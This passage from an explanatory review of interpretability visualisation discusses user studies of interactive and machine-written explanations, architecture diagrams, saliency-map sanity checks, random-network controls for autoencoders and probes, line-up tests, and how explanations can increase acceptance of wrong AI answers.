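*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment on this question, tested explanations of a university admissions algorithm and analysed answers from 199 online workers. The algorithm used a simple weighted sum of attributes, such as test scores, to put each applicant into one of four classes from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

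The researchers assigned people at random to five groups. Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, and two could only browse fixed profiles. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up. The fifth group, the control, saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances. The averages below are calculated from the published regression table.

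| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes. These figures are a little too high, because the regression behind them evidently counts the control group among the static ones. Interaction still clearly helped. Compared with the equivalent static explanation, it added 1.8 correct answers without the bar chart and 1.5 with it, and took a little over four minutes longer in each case. The bar chart added less, between 0.6 and 0.8 of a correct answer, and unlike interaction, it didn't make people feel that they understood the algorithm better. None of the explanations changed how much people trusted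 the algorithm.

Wu asks the class why interaction helped. One possible reason is practice, since seven of the 12 questions were about the effect of changing an attribute, which people with adjustable profiles had already been doing. Another is time, since they spent over 50% longer than the static groups. The experiment can't separate these reasons. A weighted sum is also much easier to learn by trial and error than a neural network. Raising a test score by ten points always adds the same amount to a weighted sum, but changing one word in a prompt can have quite different effects depending on the other words. A few trials may therefore make users of a language model overconfident.

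*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied how 24 people used explanations of a model that identifies birds, in sessions of about 90 minutes. They could filter the information, overlay names on parts of the image, or edit the image and see how the explanation changed. Participants felt that interaction helped them connect coloured pixels with parts of the bird and find what they wanted quickly. Because the study examined perceptions, it is stronger evidence that such controls are convenient than that they improve accuracy.

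### Explanations written by a machine

A tool can also have a language model describe each picture. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Aaron Eidt and Nils Feldhus present a web application that shows attribution heatmaps, maps that compare a prompt with known types of task, and circuit graphs. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, uses each picture and some of its data to write an explanation in plain language.

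Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, answered three multiple-choice questions about each kind of picture. The experts scored 100 per cent, the intermediate group 98 per cent and the novices 95 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations narrowed the gap between experts and novices.

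The results don't establish this. No group answered the questions without the machine-written text, so the questions may just have been easy. On average, the novices missed less than half a question out of nine, so the experts could hardly have done better. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The students also often asked the person running the session for help.

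The students' opinions are more informative. They found the main circuit graph overwhelming but praised a view that let them explore a small part of it. They rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that users prefer interactive pictures to static ones, but the pictures also differed in what they showed, and the heatmap was itself interactive.

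Machine-written text can add errors. ELIA checks for them by splitting each explanation into statements and comparing these with the data. For one attribution method, 9 of 68 statements failed. The check can also accept unsupported statements. It accepted one saying that early layers handle the basic elements of the text, partly because this is a "well-established general principle", which is not evidence about the prompt on the screen. Readers would be safer with a short description of what the picture shows and a link from each statement to the number behind it.

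The extra reading may add a little time or a lot. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added machine-written explanations to charts about a model's behaviour. Among 128 people, the median time per page rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. In a separate sample of 63, it rose by 80 to 158 per cent, depending on the scenario. The paper does not explain the difference.

### What studies of teaching tools measured

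A tool can do well on one of learning, liking and use without doing well on the others. CNN Explainer's study measured how much students liked the tool. The 16 students used it for part of a 50-minute session while thinking aloud, then rated it. Every average rating was above 6 out of 7 except the one for "easy to understand". The students took no test, so the claim that they gained a better understanding rests on their comments and the researchers' observations. Some could follow each calculation but didn't know why the network needed it. For example, one student asked why a layer keeps the largest value and not the smallest.

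Transformer Explainer has had over 490,000 users, which shows interest. Its developers, Cho and colleagues, also measured learning. They randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to use the tool, read a blog post by Jay Alammar or watch a video series by 3Blue1Brown. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a seven-question quiz without the material. The researchers excluded 38 people who failed simple questions about the material or showed other signs of inattention, leaving 90 in the analysis.

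Users of the tool got 73.3 per cent of the answers right, significantly more than either of the other groups. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the tool was better, but the result would also narrowly pass the stricter two-sided test. People who had watched the videos thought they understood about as much as the tool's users, although they scored lower.

The tool's advantage varied by topic. Its advantage over the blog was significant for output probabilities, which learners could change with sliders, and its advantage over the video was significant for the overall architecture. For attention, it fell just short of significance against both. Scores were comparatively low for the MLP, the only topic without interactive elements of its own. This pattern fits the idea that interaction helped, but the tool also had a different layout and a guided tour, and the study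 didn't test these separately. Learners took the quiz straight after the lesson, and its questions were general, such as why a transformer uses several attention heads. It didn't test whether learners could work out what a transformer would do with a new sentence, or whether they remembered anything a week later.

A test of interaction is fairer when the content stays the same. Lincroft and colleagues describe a study that compared four interactive articles, one of them about language models, with static PDF versions and with no tutorial. They cite it to support a warning that superficial interaction may not be enough to teach people about language models.

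Teachers also have to choose between showing a large current model and giving learners live results for any text they type. Lincroft and colleagues know of no tool that does both, because a browser can't run such a model. AnimatedLLM uses results computed in advance from several models, so it can show larger ones but can't respond to new text. GPT-2 is enough for teaching how attention works, since learners gain more from changing the input than from a larger model.

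### Architecture diagrams

An architecture diagram shows a network's layers and the connections between them, but none of the values it has learned. Researchers use it to present new designs, and teachers use it to introduce familiar ones. These diagrams share some conventions but follow no common standard. *Net2Vis* (Bäuerle, van Onzenoodt and Ropinski, 2019) reviewed 751 such figures published at two leading computer vision conferences between 2013 and 2019.

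| Convention | Share of figures |
|---|---|
| Data flows from left to right | 81.6% |
| Lines connect the layers | 73.4% |
| Examples of the input or output | 73.1% |
| Arrowheads show the direction | 65.9% |
| Several layers drawn as one | 63.4% |
| Layers drawn in three dimensions | 50.2% |
| A legend explains the combined layers | 15.2% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a reader can't tell what a combined box contains unless the figure or the text explains it. The third dimension usually adds no information. Three people who had published diagrams told Bäuerle and colleagues that they used a third dimension because the data were three-dimensional, and all three agreed that it made the figure more complex.

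Net2Vis draws a diagram automatically from the network's code. Each layer is a flat shape whose height shows the image resolution and whose width shows the number of channels. If a layer reduces the resolution, its right side is shorter than its left. Colour shows the type of layer. The program combines repeated sequences of layers and explains them in a legend, which reduced the diagram of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 177 shapes to 21.

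Sixteen people who had just finished a one-week course answered eight questions about each of nine networks, once with the published diagram and once with the Net2Vis diagram. They got 75.2 per cent right with Net2Vis and 70.3 per cent with the published diagrams. Nearly all of the difference came from two questions about properties that the Net2Vis shapes were designed to show. With Net2Vis, people were better at counting how often the network reduces the resolution (74 per cent right against 51) and how often it increases the number of channels (52 against 38).

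Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2025), in *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams*, used interviews and card sorting to study how people make and read these diagrams. They found that many are hard to interpret because they are ambiguous and differ so much from one another, and that people's preferences also differ widely.

Kasperski's master's thesis, *A New Visual Notation For The Design Of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), proposes a common set of symbols for ten types of layer and four activation functions. Kasperski objects that most existing tools draw nearly every layer as a rectangle, so readers depend on the text inside. The new notation uses a small square within a larger one for a layer that scans an image, and crossing lines for a layer that connects every input to every output. Users can fold a group of layers into a single box.

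These two symbols resemble what the layers do, but others are less helpful. The symbol for attention, an exclamation mark in a circle, suggests importance but doesn't show that information moves between tokens. The symbol for normalisation is a bell curve, which could mislead readers because normalisation rescales activations without giving them a bell-shaped distribution. Kasperski acknowledges this risk but accepts it because people recognise the curve. The evidence so far is a pilot study in which two researchers built a small network and both rated the icons 5 out of 5. Neither had to read somebody else's diagram, although the main purpose of a common notation is to help people do that.

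Until a standard exists, a diagram of GPT-2 could follow the majority and run from left to right, in two dimensions. GPT-2's 12 blocks all have the same design, so the diagram needs to show only one, with "× 12" beside it and the size of the data at each end. That is enough for a reader of a paper, but a student needs a way to open the block and follow the four tokens of "Data visualization empowers" through attention and the MLP. A single block marked "× 61" would be wrong for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, because its layers compress older text by different amounts.

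## Testing whether the picture is true and is read correctly

A picture can misrepresent the network, or it can be accurate and still mislead its readers. A saliency map that looks the same whatever the network has learned misrepresents the network. Coloured text can show scores accurately, yet people rate long words differently from short ones with the same score. Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the other, so each needs its own test. It makes sense to test the picture's accuracy first, since most of those tests need little more than computing time, and to recruit readers only for pictures that pass.

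### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They drew a map for a trained image classifier, then replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and redrew the map after each step. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network, because it would look no different if the network had learned nothing.

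| Method | What it computes | Map after the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the output responds to each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | How strongly the output responds to the last layer of image detectors | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Each pixel's gradient times its value | Outline still recognisable, signs scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline image and the real one | Outline still recognisable, signs scrambled |
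| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Unchanged |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Unchanged |

The maps that failed looked convincing. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network or training data. People expect a good explanation of "bird" to outline the bird, so they can't detect this failure by looking at one map.

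Gradient × input gives these results because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel with a value of zero scores zero in any network. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and those of its randomised copy are −0.1, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.4 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.5 for the copy. A map that shows only the size of each product highlights the same two pixels for both networks. If positive and negative scores have different hues, the reader can see that the third pixel's score changes sign.

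Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which memorised over 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps also changed but still highlighted plausible parts of the image, and integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit. An analyst could easily have mistaken either of these last two kinds of map for a real explanation.

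*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted that object and its map looked different from a random network's. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, and it is also a reason for makers to run the test on their own data instead of relying on a published list of good methods. Researchers still use the test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed as they should.

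Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program that converted the weights into meaningless speckles would pass easily.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Feature pages need a similar control. A sparse autoencoder is itself trained, so it may find patterns in the text even if the network being studied has learned nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers computed the labels' fuzz scores. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for the smallest ones.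 As a further control, the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

That control suggests that an autoencoder can find a "span" direction in an ordinary random network because the token "span" still gets the same embedding every time, and random layers can pass on enough of it. The label "the token 'span'" is then correct and easy to score, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

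Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t* in its strongest examples. A feature that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. A feature page could print this number beside the label's score at almost no cost.

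Most replies defended the autoencoders and criticised the scores. In an online discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter bet that features from random networks would be much worse in quality than features from real ones. Another noted that each of the three sample features they had seen from the random networks responded to a single token. Heap and colleagues largely agree, saying that autoencoders may capture much more in trained models than in random ones and that the average scores don't show this. They also note that a 2023 study of one-layer transformers found a clear difference in scores between the two.

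In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version's labels scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both), compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

The small gap is less alarming than it seems, because a direction counted as "close" to its starting point if the cosine between them was at least 0.8. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction at a right angle to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restricted features had plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed at random what each feature responds to, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

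Korznikov and colleagues found stronger evidence against the usual measures in an experiment with synthetic data. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general. A page that reports a good reconstruction score therefore still needs other evidence that its features belong to the network.

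### How many random networks to compare

Random networks differ from each other, so a single one is a poor control if the real result is only slightly better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to photographs. It recommends giving the finding a score, computing the same score for *B* random networks, and calculating

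*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If the real network beats all 19 random networks, *p* is 1/20, or 0.05. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.0099.

The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT were better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random versions. A line chart of probe accuracy by layer should therefore include a line for random networks as well as one for guessing, or readers will credit the network with information that was already in the words.

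The maker also has to decide which parts of the network to randomise. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. With the embeddings kept and the later blocks randomised, the figure fell to about 38 per cent at the last layer. The trained blocks did better than the randomised ones. Keeping the embeddings shows what the trained blocks add, whereas randomising everything would have tested the whole network at once.

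### Hiding the real plot in a line-up

Many patterns have no obvious score because someone has only noticed them in a plot. To test these, Buja and colleagues (2009) proposed the line-up, which works like a police identity parade. The maker hides the real plot among others, usually 19, made from data without the pattern, called null plots. If a viewer who hasn't seen the real plot picks it out, either the pattern is real or the viewer picked it by luck, which has a 1 in 20 chance of happening with 19 null plots.

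Suppose someone draws a UMAP of 200 features and says that the 24 with labels about food form a cluster. Testing this claim takes four steps.

1. Write down the claim and the rule for deciding which labels are about food.
2. Copy the map 19 times. In each copy, colour 24 features drawn at random from the 200, which removes any link between food and position but keeps the shape of the map.
3. Put the real map in a random place, say thirteenth, and use orange for the 24 features and grey for the rest in all 20 plots.
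4. Ask someone new to the map in which plot the orange points are most tightly grouped.

If the viewer picks plot 13, that is fair evidence that features about food lie near each other on this map. Testing whether they are also close in the full space requires the checks on projections described earlier. If the maker chose food after noticing the cluster, the test needs a new set of features.

A claim that the features form separate groups, whatever their labels, needs different null plots, because shuffling the colours would leave the groups where they are. For each null plot, the maker could instead shuffle each coordinate among the 200 features, restore each feature's original length, and run UMAP again. UMAP draws clumps even from pure noise, so the real map supports the claim only if it looks more clustered than the null plots.

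*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) points out that it is hard to make null plots that lack the pattern but otherwise match the real plot. If the null plots come out round and the real plot is long and thin, the viewer may choose the real one for its outline. Asking viewers why they chose a plot helps to catch this, and *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) describes such questions as an advantage of the method. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) warns against giving the real data a colour of their own, a cruder mistake that makes them stand out whether or not there is a pattern.

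Null plots must also go through the same selection as the real one. Lecture slides from CUSO (2015), a Swiss university network, show 48 wasps of four types, with 40 measurements per wasp, in the flat view that best separates the types. With so many measurements and so few wasps, a program can find a view that separates almost any four groups. A fair line-up therefore requires shuffling the types and searching for the best view again for each null plot. Similarly, someone who tried ten UMAP settings and kept the clearest map has to do the same for each null plot.

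The result is more convincing when several viewers pick the real plot, but less so if they all see the same 20 plots, because they may all notice the same oddity. If five people guess independently, the chance that at least two pick the real plot is about 2 per cent. If all five judge in exactly the same way, the chance that they all pick the real plot by luck is still 1 in 20. Giving each person 19 new null plots reduces that chance to 1 in 96, because the real plot then has to stand out from 95 others.

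A viewer can pick the wrong plot even when there is a real pattern, because success depends on how strong the pattern is and how good the viewer is at seeing it, as *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) notes. People who make visualisations can improve their own skill by looking at null plots to learn what chance looks like, an exercise that Wickham, Cook and colleagues call the "Rorschach" in *Graphical inference for infovis*.

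### Asking people to predict the network

A true picture that shows a real pattern may still be useless to its readers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict an image classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed results from 723, about 30 in each group. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw a saliency map for each image they studied. Nobody saw maps for the new images, because people can sometimes get the answer from a map without learning anything about the network.

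There were three tasks. In the first, the network relied on the background, such as snow, to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, which look similar and which it often confused. Half of the network's answers were wrong in the husky and fox tasks, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the animal.

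The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds, calculated from the published results. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no map.

| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Map that ignores the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83* | 59 |
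| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| GradCAM | 82* | 83 | 54 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 75* | 83 | 55 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 80 | 57 |

GradCAM passed the test with random weights and was the most helpful method for huskies and wolves, but its users had the lowest score of all for foxes. Colin, Fel and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not which features of those parts mattered. A highlight on snow is enough to explain the husky mistakes, but a highlight on a fox's ear leaves open whether the ear's shape, size or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A standard computed measure of how faithful each map is to the network did not predict which maps would help.

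The study could have missed a small benefit for foxes. With 30 people answering 21 questions each, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, even if people within a group differed only by luck.

The same design would work for shaded text or feature pages whose goal is global understanding. For other goals, the task should be whatever readers are meant to be able to do after seeing the picture. To test a picture meant for debugging, the maker could plant wrong labels and count how many readers find. Readers' confidence can't replace such a task, because in the study of feature panels, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, on which they scored lowest.

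### Pictures that persuade people to accept wrong answers

When a picture is meant to help people decide whether to accept an AI's answer, the quality of their decisions matters more than whether they can predict the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions but the AI would have done better alone. In one study, people identified fake reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0 per cent. When the AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

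Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged reviews of beer or books, or answered law-school admission questions. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

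Total accuracy can hide this. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and anyone who rejects its answer gives the opposite one.

| | Accept a right answer | Accept a wrong answer | People's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 80% | 40% | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| With explanation | 85% | 60% | 68 + 8 = 76 |

The explanation seems to leave the total unchanged, but people accept 50% more wrong answers with it. Any study of such a picture should therefore report results separately for right and wrong answers.

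In a pilot study with 50 people per group, Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of highlighting words in beer reviews. Highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer made people rely on it more when it was wrong. Marking the words for the opposite answer in a second colour weakened this effect, perhaps because readers noticed evidence they would otherwise have skipped, such as a complaint at the end of a review. This is another reason to show negative attributions, although highlighting both sides did not improve overall accuracy either.

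### A checklist

| Test, in order | Warning sign | Fault it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the picture with random weights | It hardly changes | It shows the input, not what the network learned |
| Label features from an untrained copy | The labels score as well | The scores reward patterns already in the text |
| Redraw a projection with other seeds and settings | The pattern moves or disappears | It belongs to one run |
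| Hide the plot in a line-up of 20 | New viewers can't find it | The pattern may be chance |
| Change the parts that a graph connects | The output doesn't change as the graph predicts | The graph misstates cause and effect |
| Ask readers to rate single values | Equal scores get unequal ratings | The encoding distorts the numbers |
| Ask readers to predict new cases without the picture | They do no better than people who never saw it | The picture doesn't teach what its goal requires |
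| Count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately | Both rise | The picture persuades people without helping them judge |
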